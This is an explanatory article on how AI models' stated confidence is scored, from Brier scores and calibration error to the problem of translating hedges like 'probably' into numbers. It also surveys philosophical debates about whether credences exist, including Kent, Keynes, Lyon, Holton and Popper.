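# Expressing and evaluating AI confidence in words instead of numbers

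## What the standard measures of confidence require

Answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often come with an indication of confidence, either in ordinary words ("probably", "I think", "almost certainly") or, usually when someone has asked for it, as a percentage. People who act on an answer without checking it have reason to care whether that indication is reliable. Researchers test this with measures that come largely from statistics and weather forecasting and were designed for probabilities, not words.

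Suppose a user asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and it replies "Probably 1932". Asked again in a fresh conversation, the same model replies "1932, and I am 70% confident". Both replies name the right year, but that doesn't show that either expressed the right amount of confidence, since a blind guess could have been worded the same way. An evaluator can judge the 70% by assigning a penalty that depends on the number and on whether the year was right, or by collecting all the answers the model gave at 70% and checking whether about 70% of them were right. Both methods use the stated number, so it is much less clear how to judge "probably".

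A credence is a level of confidence in a proposition, represented as a number from 0, for certainty that it is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true (Joyce, *Accuracy and Coherence*). Numerical confidence is confidence stated as a number, as in "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, 2011). A confidence phrase is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is, such as "probably"; research papers also call it a hedge, epistemic marker or certainty phrase. A credence is a state of mind, which a stated number or phrase can misreport. Philosophers dispute whether people or models have credences at all, but the standard formulas assume there is one to report.

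### Scoring a single answer

A scoring rule assigns a score based on the forecast and the event that then happens (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Let q be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (q − y)². The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Both are penalties in this form, so lower is better. Some authors flip the sign, and some add up the Brier score over both outcomes, which only doubles it.

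| Stated confidence | Brier, answer right | Brier, answer wrong | Logarithmic, answer right | Logarithmic, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The two rules differ most at the extremes. The Brier penalty for a single mistake is at most 1, but one wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes a model's average logarithmic score infinite, however good its other answers are.

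What recommends both is that neither rewards exaggeration. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, state the condition for a yes-or-no event: a rule is proper if a forecaster with credence p minimises her expected penalty by reporting p, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. A forecaster with credence p who reports q expects to pay (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, which comes to

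p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

This expands to q² − 2pq + p, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only at q = p, and the second is the same whatever the report. With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest report, 0.25 for a report of 90%, and 0.30 for a report of 100%. The expected logarithmic penalty, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also smallest at q = p, the only point where its derivative is zero.

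Some scoring rules that look just as reasonable do not reward forecasters for reporting their true credence. One such rule sets the penalty at |q − y|, the distance between the stated probability q and the truth y. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when q is 1, so she expects to do best by claiming certainty. Joyce gives the example of someone who thinks a die is fair. She has a credence of 5/6 that it will not land on one, 5/6 that it will not land on two, and so on for each face. Under this rule, she should expect a lower total penalty if she is certain of all six claims, even though they cannot all be true.

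Ordinary accuracy has a milder flaw. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the zero-one score, which rewards a forecast if the outcome it ranks as most likely occurs. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who is 70% confident expects the same reward for reporting 51%, 70% or 99%. A benchmark that counts only right answers therefore doesn't reward reporting the right degree of confidence.

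The proof shows that an honest report has the best expected score for a forecaster who has a credence and is trying to minimise the penalty. It does not show that a language model answering a prompt meets either condition. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), who tested stated confidence in 15 language models in *ConfidenceBench*, concede that the percentages they collected may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's habit of following instructions.

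A Brier score also means little without a point of comparison. The usual one is a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall share of right answers. If that share is 70%, this forecaster scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) recommends a skill score that measures improvement over this baseline, on a scale where 0 means matching it and 1 means perfect forecasts.

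### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of such statements that turn out true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability that an answer is right, given that the stated confidence is p, should equal p for every p between 0 and 1. No finite sample can test this at every value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

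ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of right answers in the bin, and conf(b) is the average confidence stated there.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 75%. It states 60% on the other 40 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 65%. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins with gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. With only two bins, split at 50%, all 100 answers fall in the upper bin, where the average stated confidence is 78% and the accuracy is 71%. The ECE drops to 0.07 because the overconfidence at 90% and the underconfidence at 60% partly cancel out. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report ECE with ten bins but warn that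 it is sensitive to the choice of bins, and they make the Brier score their main measure because it needs none.

A larger problem with ECE is that it doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 50 right, and states 50% confidence every time. All the answers fall into one bin, where stated confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar case in weather forecasting, a forecast that repeats the historical record for the date. It is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is.

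The model lacks discrimination, the degree to which right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the overall confidence level. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after a model reasons, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because confidence can match accuracy on average and still not separate right answers from wrong ones.

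The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Joyce describes a 1973 proof by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that the score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the share of correct answers at that confidence. The discrimination part is the average variance in correctness within each group of answers that share a confidence level. It is zero when every group is entirely correct or entirely incorrect. The table shows both parts for three imaginary models, each with 50 correct answers out of 100.

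| What the model states | ECE | AUROC | Brier, calibration part | Brier, discrimination part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 10% on 50 (5 right) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 65% on every right answer, 55% on every wrong one | 0.45 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The model that states 65% and 55% has by far the worst ECE, but it is also the easiest to repair, since anyone who knows the pattern can read 65% as "right" and 55% as "wrong". No relabelling can separate right answers from wrong ones for the model that always states 50%. Guo and colleagues compared correction methods that are relabellings of this general kind, and found that a rescaling with one adjustable parameter often brought an overconfident network close to calibration.

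A study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues shows how these quantities get mixed up in practice. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, asked each model for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and ran the set three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%. They name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated and conclude that a more accurate model is not always better calibrated. But both models have a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimals, so comparing them gives that conclusion little support. The Brier score also doesn't measure calibration alone, as Murphy's split shows. The other models' results are better evidence. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for a forecaster who guesses among four options and always states 25%, and some of those five were reasonably accurate.

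All of these measures evaluate the confidence a model reports, not whether it acts on that confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment with increasing penalties for wrong answers on three sets of questions. ECE and Brier scores stayed stable throughout, but the models did not use their own confidence to decide when to decline to answer.

### A word in place of the number

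The Brier score, (q − y)², and the logarithmic score both require a numerical probability, so neither can be computed from the word "probably". Expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin. All the answers marked "probably" can go in one bin b, and the fraction that are right is acc(b). But conf(b) is an average of stated numbers, so it can't be computed from words alone.

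An evaluator can assign a probability to a confidence phrase, but the measured calibration then depends on the probability chosen. Suppose a model marks 100 answers "probably" and 70 of them are right. If the evaluator reads "probably" as 70%, the model is perfectly calibrated. If the evaluator reads it as 60%, the model appears underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.10, and at 85% it appears overconfident, with an error of 0.15. AUROC needs only the order of the confidence levels, but someone must still decide whether "I think" ranks above or below "probably".

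Evaluators often make this choice without drawing attention to it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues count any reply without a readable choice of letter as a refusal, including replies in which the model only expresses its uncertainty in words. They score every refusal as a random choice at 25% confidence. This is reasonable, because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most on hard questions look better than they are, but the 25% is the evaluators' assumption rather than a confidence level the model reported.

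*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a second language model to read each sentence and score its confidence from 0 to 100, based only on tone and hedging, with average human ratings of certain phrases as a guide. The model's instructions include rules for cases that the wording alone doesn't settle. A short answer with no hedging should score close to 100, so an answer that doesn't mention confidence is treated as nearly certain. A refusal to answer should score close to 0, unless it firmly states that information is lacking, in which case it should score close to 100. Another evaluator could reasonably choose different rules, which would change the calibration error.

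### Sherman Kent's odds

Intelligence analysts ran into the same gap in the 1950s. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Sherman Kent, 1964) describes a paper that the Board of National Estimates, on which Kent sat, approved in March 1951. The paper called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which surprised the official, because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

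No attack came, so under the Brier score the board member who meant 20% gets a penalty of 0.04 and the one who meant 80% gets 0.64, even though both had signed the same sentence.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart matching phrases to odds. They first chose eleven phrases and looked for odds to fit them, but gave up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. For the second version, they started from the odds and set five steps between certainty and impossibility: "almost certain" for 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" for 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" for 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" for 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" for 7%, give or take 5. Kent did not follow the chart exactly in his note to readers, which explained "unlikely", a listed synonym of "probably not", as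 about one chance in four rather than 30%.

The resistance came from colleagues Kent called "poets", in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself. The poets held that writing about human affairs can convey likelihood only broadly, and one accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Their best argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer encodes it. Kent accepted this point but deplored it. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary after meeting inertia and opposition and after Foster, his only firm ally, left early on. He thought a fixed list would have restricted the prose intolerably even without the poets. People also kept adding legitimate synonyms, and nobody could tell the head of the agency that a phrase he had just written in was not allowed. The CIA wrote in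 its later introduction to Kent's essay that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail", though many organisations have since published codebooks, which are tables like his that assign a probability or a range to each phrase.

Stacked phrases such as "we believe it is likely" are ambiguous. If each half means 75%, multiplying them gives about 56%, which writers rarely intend. Kent would have ruled that only "likely" expresses the odds. The same ambiguity arises when a language model writes "I think it's probably 1932". Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for matters that are neither certain nor impossible and on which the analyst can give no odds. Under that definition, an evaluator who converts a model's "possible" into a percentage is scoring a forecast that the model did not make.

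"Probably" is one of the easier cases. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which accompanied the essay, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

An evaluator can translate the "probably" in "Probably 1932" into a number, as Kent's chart did, and apply the formulas unchanged. The evaluator can also treat the word as a range and score that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes imprecise credences, which people report in sentences like "I'm 50%–70% sure". It also describes comparative confidence, which means being more confident in one claim than in another without giving either a number. This suggests using only the word's rank among the model's other phrases. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares the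 wording with the model's internal state instead of the facts, although its formula still needs a number for how decisive the wording sounds. Alternatively, the evaluator can measure what "probably" led the person who asked to believe or do.

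## Philosophical objections to numerical credence

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that a forecaster has a numerical credence, such as 0.7, and shows that she expects to score best by reporting it. Several philosophers reject this assumption. Some hold that many beliefs have no numerical credence, others that people have no degrees of belief at all, and others that the number is part of what a person believes rather than how firmly she believes it. Other critics doubt that scoring rules can show that credences ought to be probabilities, and some followers of Karl Popper think confidence is the wrong thing to measure. Every method of evaluating a confidence phrase assumes something about the underlying belief, so each objection undermines some methods but not others.

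### Probabilities without numbers

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some probabilities have no numerical value. He took a probability to be a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. He thought we can put a number on that relation only if we can divide the possibilities into equally probable cases, as we can with dice or cards. In his view, most of the probabilities we reason with have no number because most evidence, such as testimony in court or the look of the sky, allows no such division.

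Keynes also denied that we can always compare two probabilities. Suppose someone about to go for a walk sees that the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes held that rain need not be more likely than no rain, less likely, or equally likely. He compared this with similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles both one bound in blue morocco and one bound in red calf, but there may be no fact about which resemblance is closer, since one is in the leather and the other is in the colour.

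When the walker can't say whether rain is more likely than not, the two possibilities seem to be incomparable rather than equally likely. If they were equally likely, one more dark cloud would make rain more likely than no rain. But a walker who couldn't compare them before the extra cloud usually can't compare them afterward either.

The best-known reply came from Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and proposed to measure a belief by its effect on action. The walker must take her umbrella or leave it. If we vary how inconvenient it is to carry, she will switch at some point, and we can infer from that point what probability of rain she is acting on. Keynes had already said that her decision would be arbitrary in such a case. If he was right, her switching point could change from day to day on the same evidence. Ramsey's method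 gives a number for anyone who chooses consistently, but it doesn't show that the number existed before we forced the choice.

On Keynes's view, a codebook that defines "probably" as 75% will sometimes assign a number when the evidence doesn't support any number. Ranking the phrases isn't always safe either, because the probability of "likely" rain may not be comparable with that of a "very likely" court verdict. An evaluator could still count how many claims marked "probably" came true, or check whether listeners acted on a forecast of rain by taking umbrellas. Where probabilities can be compared, the comparisons may be enough to explain what a credence is. The philosopher Konek examines three versions of this idea.

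### Imprecise and vague belief

Many philosophers who share Keynes's doubts still use numbers to represent credence, but don't require a single number. Such models have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Lyon's *Vague Credence* (2015) explains the motive with a ball drawn from an urn of 100, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in unknown proportion. Your credence that the ball is black should be 0.3, but the evidence only limits your credence that it is blue to between 0 and 0.7. Some philosophers let you adopt any credence within those limits. Others, including Joyce, think your credence should be the whole range, which they represent by a credal set, a set of probability functions that all fit the evidence. He thinks a sharp number is the wrong response to incomplete or equivocal data, even for someone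 who reasons perfectly. This is his main reason for using a range, rather than any claim that people are bad at introspection.

Lyon borrows a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi between two situations that a person who says "about 80%, give or take 10" could be in. She may have an exact credence that she can't report exactly, for lack of time or self-knowledge, or the belief itself may have no exact degree to measure. A codebook that translates "probably" into a number estimates the speaker's exact credence, so it can be right only if she has one.

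Lyon then argues that a range is usually too exact as well. His first premise is that a rational credence must match the character of the evidence for it. His second is that ordinary evidence is mostly vague, since so much of it comes from what other people tell us in vague words. He concludes that most rational credences are vague and have no exact limits. On this view, if you learn only that about 30 of the balls are black, the range from 0 to 0.7 misdescribes your credence that the ball is blue, and so does any other range or number. The first premise is the weak point, because Lyon assumes it and admits that he knows of no argument for or against it. Someone who thinks that vague evidence permits a sharp credence therefore has little reason to change their mind.

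The philosopher Patrick Maher defends the single number on practical grounds. It is simpler than a set of numbers and, he thinks, likely to be more fruitful, provided nobody takes it as a literal description of a belief. Lyon agrees, and says ranges shouldn't be taken literally either. He adds a third model, a fuzzy set, in which every possible credence belongs to the set to some degree between 0 and 1. For his own credence in rain, the degree of membership is highest at 0.8 and falls gradually on both sides. He regards all three models as imperfect but useful for different purposes. The single number summarises where a belief lies between 0 and 1, and the range summarises how spread out it is.

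Lyon tested whether the extra information in a probability range is useful. In an online experiment, 350 people answered 30 questions about future events, from geopolitics to the Academy Awards, and gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess for each. Lyon combined the best guesses into a group forecast, weighting each by 1 minus the width of its range, so that guesses with narrower ranges counted for more. Suppose Ann's best guess is 80% with a range from 70% to 90%, and Bob's is 40% with a range from 10% to 80%. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.3, so the group forecast is 69%, compared with 60% for a plain average.

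The weighted forecasts improved on the Brier scores of plain averages by 7.6% on average (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 11.1%). Replacing the best guesses with the midpoints of the ranges reduced the improvement to 4.8%. So, at least in this experiment, people's ranges and best guesses each held some information that the other lacked. But people with exact credences and a fair idea of how much they knew about each question could have given the same answers, so the result doesn't show that their beliefs were vague.

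Ranges can also prevent learning. Suppose you have no idea whether all the marbles in an urn are green, so your credence is the whole range from 0 to 1. You then draw green marbles, putting each one back. The philosopher Susanna Rinard points out that your range will stay at 0 to 1 however many you draw. Suppose the only alternative is that half the marbles are green. Ten green draws in a row raise a starting credence of 0.001 to about 0.51. But the range also includes a starting credence of one in a million, which rises only to about 0.001, and others that are smaller still. Lyon answers that someone with no evidence should have no credence at all, rather than the widest possible range. An evaluator who follows him should not convert "I have no idea" into 50%, or even into a range from 0 to 100%.

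In other cases the evaluator may assign "probably" a number or a range, as long as she treats it as a rough summary and checks that a slightly different choice would not change her verdict. A range is harder to score, because theorems limit how far any score can reward an honest range. *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* offers an alternative to sets of probabilities by treating the word "credence" as vague. It adopts supervaluationism, the theory that a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. "Her credence is above a half" can then be true even if no sentence giving an exact figure for her credence is true.

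### Belief without degrees

A more radical objection is that people have no credences, vague or otherwise. Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, name Richard Holton and Terence Horgan as philosophers who accept that people have beliefs but are sceptical that they have credences. Horgan's complaint is largely about precision. He considers it a myth that a person has an exact attitude, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards almost every proposition she understands. Holton's argument would also count against inexact degrees:

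1. A state of mind is a credence only if it represents a degree of probability, changes with new evidence roughly as probability theory requires, and guides action to match.
2. People's states of doubt do not do this, even roughly.
3. So people have no credences.

Much of the support for the second premise comes from psychology. In experiments by Barbara Malt, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy, some people read that a character in a story thought an animal was probably a dog, and others read that it was a dog. Both groups gave similar probabilities that the animal chewed slippers. The first group remembered the word "probably" but ignored it when drawing further conclusions.

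Holton also relies on a well-known problem about medical tests. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 90% of the women who have it and 9% of those who do not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a survey in which fewer than one in ten experienced physicians solved a problem of this kind when it was stated in percentages. About half solved it when the same facts were given as counts: 10 women in 1,000 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do 89 of the other 990. Holton argues that if the physicians had been reasoning with credences, the percentages should have been easier, because they are the degrees of belief used in Bayes' rule. In his view, the counts help because people are doing explicit arithmetic with beliefs about probabilities.

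This evidence is weaker than it looks because the physicians were working with figures that someone had just given them. A person could be bad at that and still have degrees of confidence about her own affairs. Holton also limits his claim to beliefs that we can put into words, so it excludes the unconscious systems behind perception, which may well use probabilities.

He proposes replacing credences with a simpler state, which he calls partial belief. Someone fully believes a claim if she treats only its truth as a live possibility, and partially believes it if she treats both its truth and its falsehood as live possibilities. For example, a Roman might hear rumours against Brutus and stop confiding in him. The Roman now allows that Brutus may or may not be honourable, but he need not have a view about which is more likely. Conversely, someone can accept that there is a tiny chance of a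 meteor destroying her city tomorrow and never plan for it.

The usual reply is that credences represent dispositions to act and were never meant to be figures in the head. If someone would pay up to 70 pence for a ticket that is worth £1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7, even if she has never heard of probability. On this view, the Roman's caution also reveals a credence, since there must be some secrets he would still tell Brutus and others he would not.

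Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that this account fails in each of its main forms. Bruno de Finetti reduces degrees of belief to betting behaviour, Richard Jeffrey uses the behaviour only as a measure, and Ramsey, David Lewis and Maher analyse credences through preferences more generally. One of Eriksson and Hájek's cases is a Zen monk who has opinions about what will happen but no preferences about it. He seems to have credences, but no bet appeals to him, so his betting cannot reveal them.

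Bets can also disturb what they are supposed to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* argues that your degree of belief in a proposition can differ from your degree of belief that it would be true if you bet on it. Suppose you are 30% confident that you will go running tomorrow. You might pay £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if you run, because owning the ticket would motivate you to run. The price would then suggest a credence of at least 60%, twice what it was before the offer.

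Unlike Holton, Eriksson and Hájek keep credences. They conclude that we should treat "degree of belief" as a basic concept and stop trying to define it through something else. This leaves evaluators with no agreed procedure for finding out which credence someone's "probably" expresses.

If Holton is right, no degree of belief lies behind the phrase, so any method that compares the phrase with one fails. He doesn't object to statements such as "there is a 70% chance of rain", which express an ordinary belief about chances, so the Brier score still applies to them. An evaluator can also check, by counting, whether people's flat statements are true more often than their hedged ones. Evaluators could still judge phrases by their effect on readers, although the slipper experiment suggests that the effect may be small.

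### Probability as part of what people believe

Holton notices that we say "I believe there is a 30% chance that she'll come" and never "I believe to the 30% level that she'll come". In ordinary speech, the number is part of what the person believes. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, agree, but they still hold that credences exist. They think that theories of decision and evidence built on credences are too successful for credences not to exist. On their account, which philosophers call the belief-first view, a credence is a belief about probability, so to have a high credence in rain is to believe that there is a high chance of rain.

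One of Buchanan and Dogramaci's arguments starts from assertion. Someone who says that rain is very likely doesn't assert anything more strongly than someone who says that rain is unlikely. Assertion has no degrees, so the probability must be part of what the speaker asserts. Sincere speakers believe what they assert, so the probability must also be part of what they believe. A defender of traditional credences can reply that "probably" expresses a state of mind without describing anything, somewhat as a groan expresses pain. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that we report such remarks by saying "Pollock told us that it is likely to rain", as though the likelihood were part of what he told us. They add that it's hard to see why ordinary speakers should be wrong about this.

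The view also explains why people find it hard to say exactly how confident they are. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that Sherlock Holmes was tall without giving an exact height, so there is none for readers to discover. In the same way, a person can believe that the chance of rain is high without believing anything about its exact value. If she says "probably" and a codebook records it as 75%, the number is more precise than her belief.

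If credences are thoughts about probability, that probability can't be physical chance. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) describes Amy, who is 50% confident that her package has arrived. She knows the physical chance is already 0 or 1, because the package either has arrived or hasn't. Defenders of the view appeal instead to evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Buchanan and Dogramaci illustrate it with a fair coin whose first toss decides whether the second toss uses a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. After the first toss, but before anyone sees the result, the physical chance of heads on the second toss is 0 or 1, while the evidential probability is one half.

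On this understanding, "It will probably rain" is true or false independently of whether it rains. If every forecast on Monday pointed to rain the next day, the remark was correct relative to Monday's evidence, and a dry Tuesday doesn't refute it. A single outcome therefore cannot settle whether "probably" was the right word. A long record can help indirectly, because if it rains only 30% of the times a forecaster says "probably", she is most likely misreading her evidence.

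It is hard to say whose evidence should determine whether a claim about probability is true. If each speaker's remark is about her own evidence, then a person who says that rain is likely and a person with other evidence who says that it is unlikely can both be right, and their disagreement disappears. To avoid this, Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that each person should assess such claims by her own present evidence. That restores the disagreement but makes truth a strange test for forecasts. Someone who knows on Tuesday that no rain fell should call Monday's "probably" false, because her evidence now gives rain a probability of 0. By the same rule, "there is a 70% chance of rain" is false for everyone who knows the outcome, whether or not it rained. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that we ought to revise views that were perfectly rational when we formed them. To judge whether a forecaster chose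 her word well, an evaluator should therefore ask whether the forecaster's evidence at the time supported a high probability, which they treat as a question of rationality, not truth.

Jackson (2021) makes one of two prominent objections to the belief-first view in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, arguing from thoughts that a person can barely understand. In her example, a daughter describes to her mother a quarrel between two friends, Billy and Erica, in one tangled sentence: according to Billy, Erica says she knows that he thinks she is angry with him. This is the most complicated thought the mother can grasp.

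1. She can grasp the claim, but nothing more complex.
2. She can have a credence in it, such as being moderately confident that it is true.
3. "Probably" followed by the claim is more complex than the claim alone.
4. Nobody can believe what she cannot grasp.
5. So the mother can have a credence without the corresponding belief about probability.

Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that the normal way to describe the mother's confidence is to say that she thinks there is a high chance that the claim is true, so the example assumes what it is meant to prove. The third step is also weaker than it seems. Jackson concedes that the mother might still follow the sentence if someone added a "not" to it, and "probably" looks no harder to add than "not". Jackson needs only one possible case in which the extra word makes the sentence too hard to follow, but a defender of the view she opposes can fairly ask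 for a reason to think such a case exists.

The other objection concerns evidence whose implications a person can't work out. In a version of Amy's story that Lennertz takes from Konek, a mathematician tells her that the package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy can't work out whether the claim is true. She knows that her evidence settles whether the package arrived, and so that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, but it seems reasonable for her to be about 50% confident. Her credence therefore can't be a belief that the evidential probability is 50%, because she knows that to be false.

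Lennertz responds by distinguishing belief from acceptance, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who accepts a claim relies on it to guide action in a particular context, without being committed to its truth. Amy may accept that the probability is 50% when she decides whether to go home early for the package, without believing it. Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a similar case, in which a meteorologist knows that a drug has impaired her ability to interpret her data. They say that her total evidence, which includes the fact about the drug, may support a probability of one half even though the data alone do not. If Lennertz is right, some confidence phrases report working assumptions, and calling such a phrase false would miss what the speaker was doing with it.

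The belief-first view changes evaluation mainly by adding a standard, which is how strongly the speaker's evidence supported the claim. Evaluators can still score stated percentages. The view also supports using rank order, since a person can believe that one thing is more likely than another without believing anything more exact. But the new standard is hard to apply, because an evaluator needs to know what evidence the speaker had and how strongly it supported the claim.

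### The charge of circularity

Buchanan and Dogramaci say their view explains why credences should obey the laws of probability. It is impossible for the chance of rain to be high while the chance of rain or snow is lower, so anyone who believes both is inconsistent. The more influential explanations appeal to scores. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, which breaks the rule that the two must add up to 1. Her total Brier penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With a credence of 0.5 in each, her penalty would be 0.50 in both cases. Joyce and others have proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are probabilities that get a lower Brier penalty in every possible outcome.

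John Norton, a philosopher of science, objects that this defence is circular because it depends on the choice of scoring rule, and the reasons for choosing a rule such as the Brier score already assume that credences should be probabilities. A raffle with three tickets, exactly one of which will win, shows why the choice matters. One player gives each ticket a credence of 1/3. Another gives each ticket 0.414, so her credences add up to about 1.24. The table gives each player's total penalty, which doesn't depend on which ticket wins.

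| Penalty on each ticket | Credence of 1/3 in each | Credence of 0.414 in each |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth, squared (Brier) | 0.667 | 0.686 |
| Distance from the truth, cubed | 0.370 | 0.343 |

The player with probabilities is certain to do better under the Brier score, which squares the distance between each credence and the truth, but certain to do worse if we cube the distances instead. Both rules give lower penalties to credences nearer the truth, so we can't choose between them on the basis of a general preference for accuracy.

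The obvious reason to prefer the Brier score is that it is strictly proper, which means that it rewards honest reports. But the proof assumed that the forecaster's credences in an event and its opposite add up to 1. Consider someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, who holds back the rest because her evidence is thin. If she weights the possible penalties by her own credences, a report of q for rain has an expected penalty of

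0.5(1 − q)² + 0.3q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. By the same reasoning, her best report for no rain is 0.375. Her reports add up to 1, though her credences do not, and neither report is honest. An evaluator who saw only the reports would take them as evidence that she thinks in probabilities, when the Brier score had in fact rewarded her for hiding that she doesn't.

Joyce offers the most promising reply. He argues that any assignment of probabilities could be right for somebody, because that person might know that the physical chances have exactly those values, and a reasonable scoring rule shouldn't push her away from them. Someone who knows that each raffle ticket has a one-third chance of winning should have a credence of 1/3 in each, and the cubed rule would penalise her for it. This is a good reason to reject the cubed rule, but it will not persuade a determined critic,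 since it assumes that chances are probabilities and that credences should match them. It also doesn't show that people who don't know the chances should have probabilistic credences, and those are the people whose credences are in dispute.

Norton's objection undercuts one argument for translating words into numbers, which is that everyone ought to have probabilities, so "probably" must stand for one. It doesn't affect the use of the Brier score to compare forecasters who have agreed to state probabilities. Evaluators can also count how often claims marked "probably" are true, and check whether they are true more often than claims marked "possibly", without relying on that argument.

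### Popper against confidence

Popper first argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory's probability is a poor guide to its worth. The more a theory says, the less probable it is. "All planets move in ellipses" can't be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", because the first claim implies the second and could be false in many more ways. Scientists want theories that say a lot, so they cannot be aiming for high probability. Popper proposed judging a theory by its corroboration, which depends on the severity of the tests it has survived. He insisted that corroboration is not a probability.

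The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, adds an argument from negation. If the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun has a credence of q, then its denial must have a credence of 1 − q. But the denial, that something other than fusion powers the sun, explains nothing. It has none of what makes the fusion theory valuable, so that value cannot be a credence. He also points out that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other. Their conjunction therefore has probability zero, yet we learn a great deal about the world from the two together.

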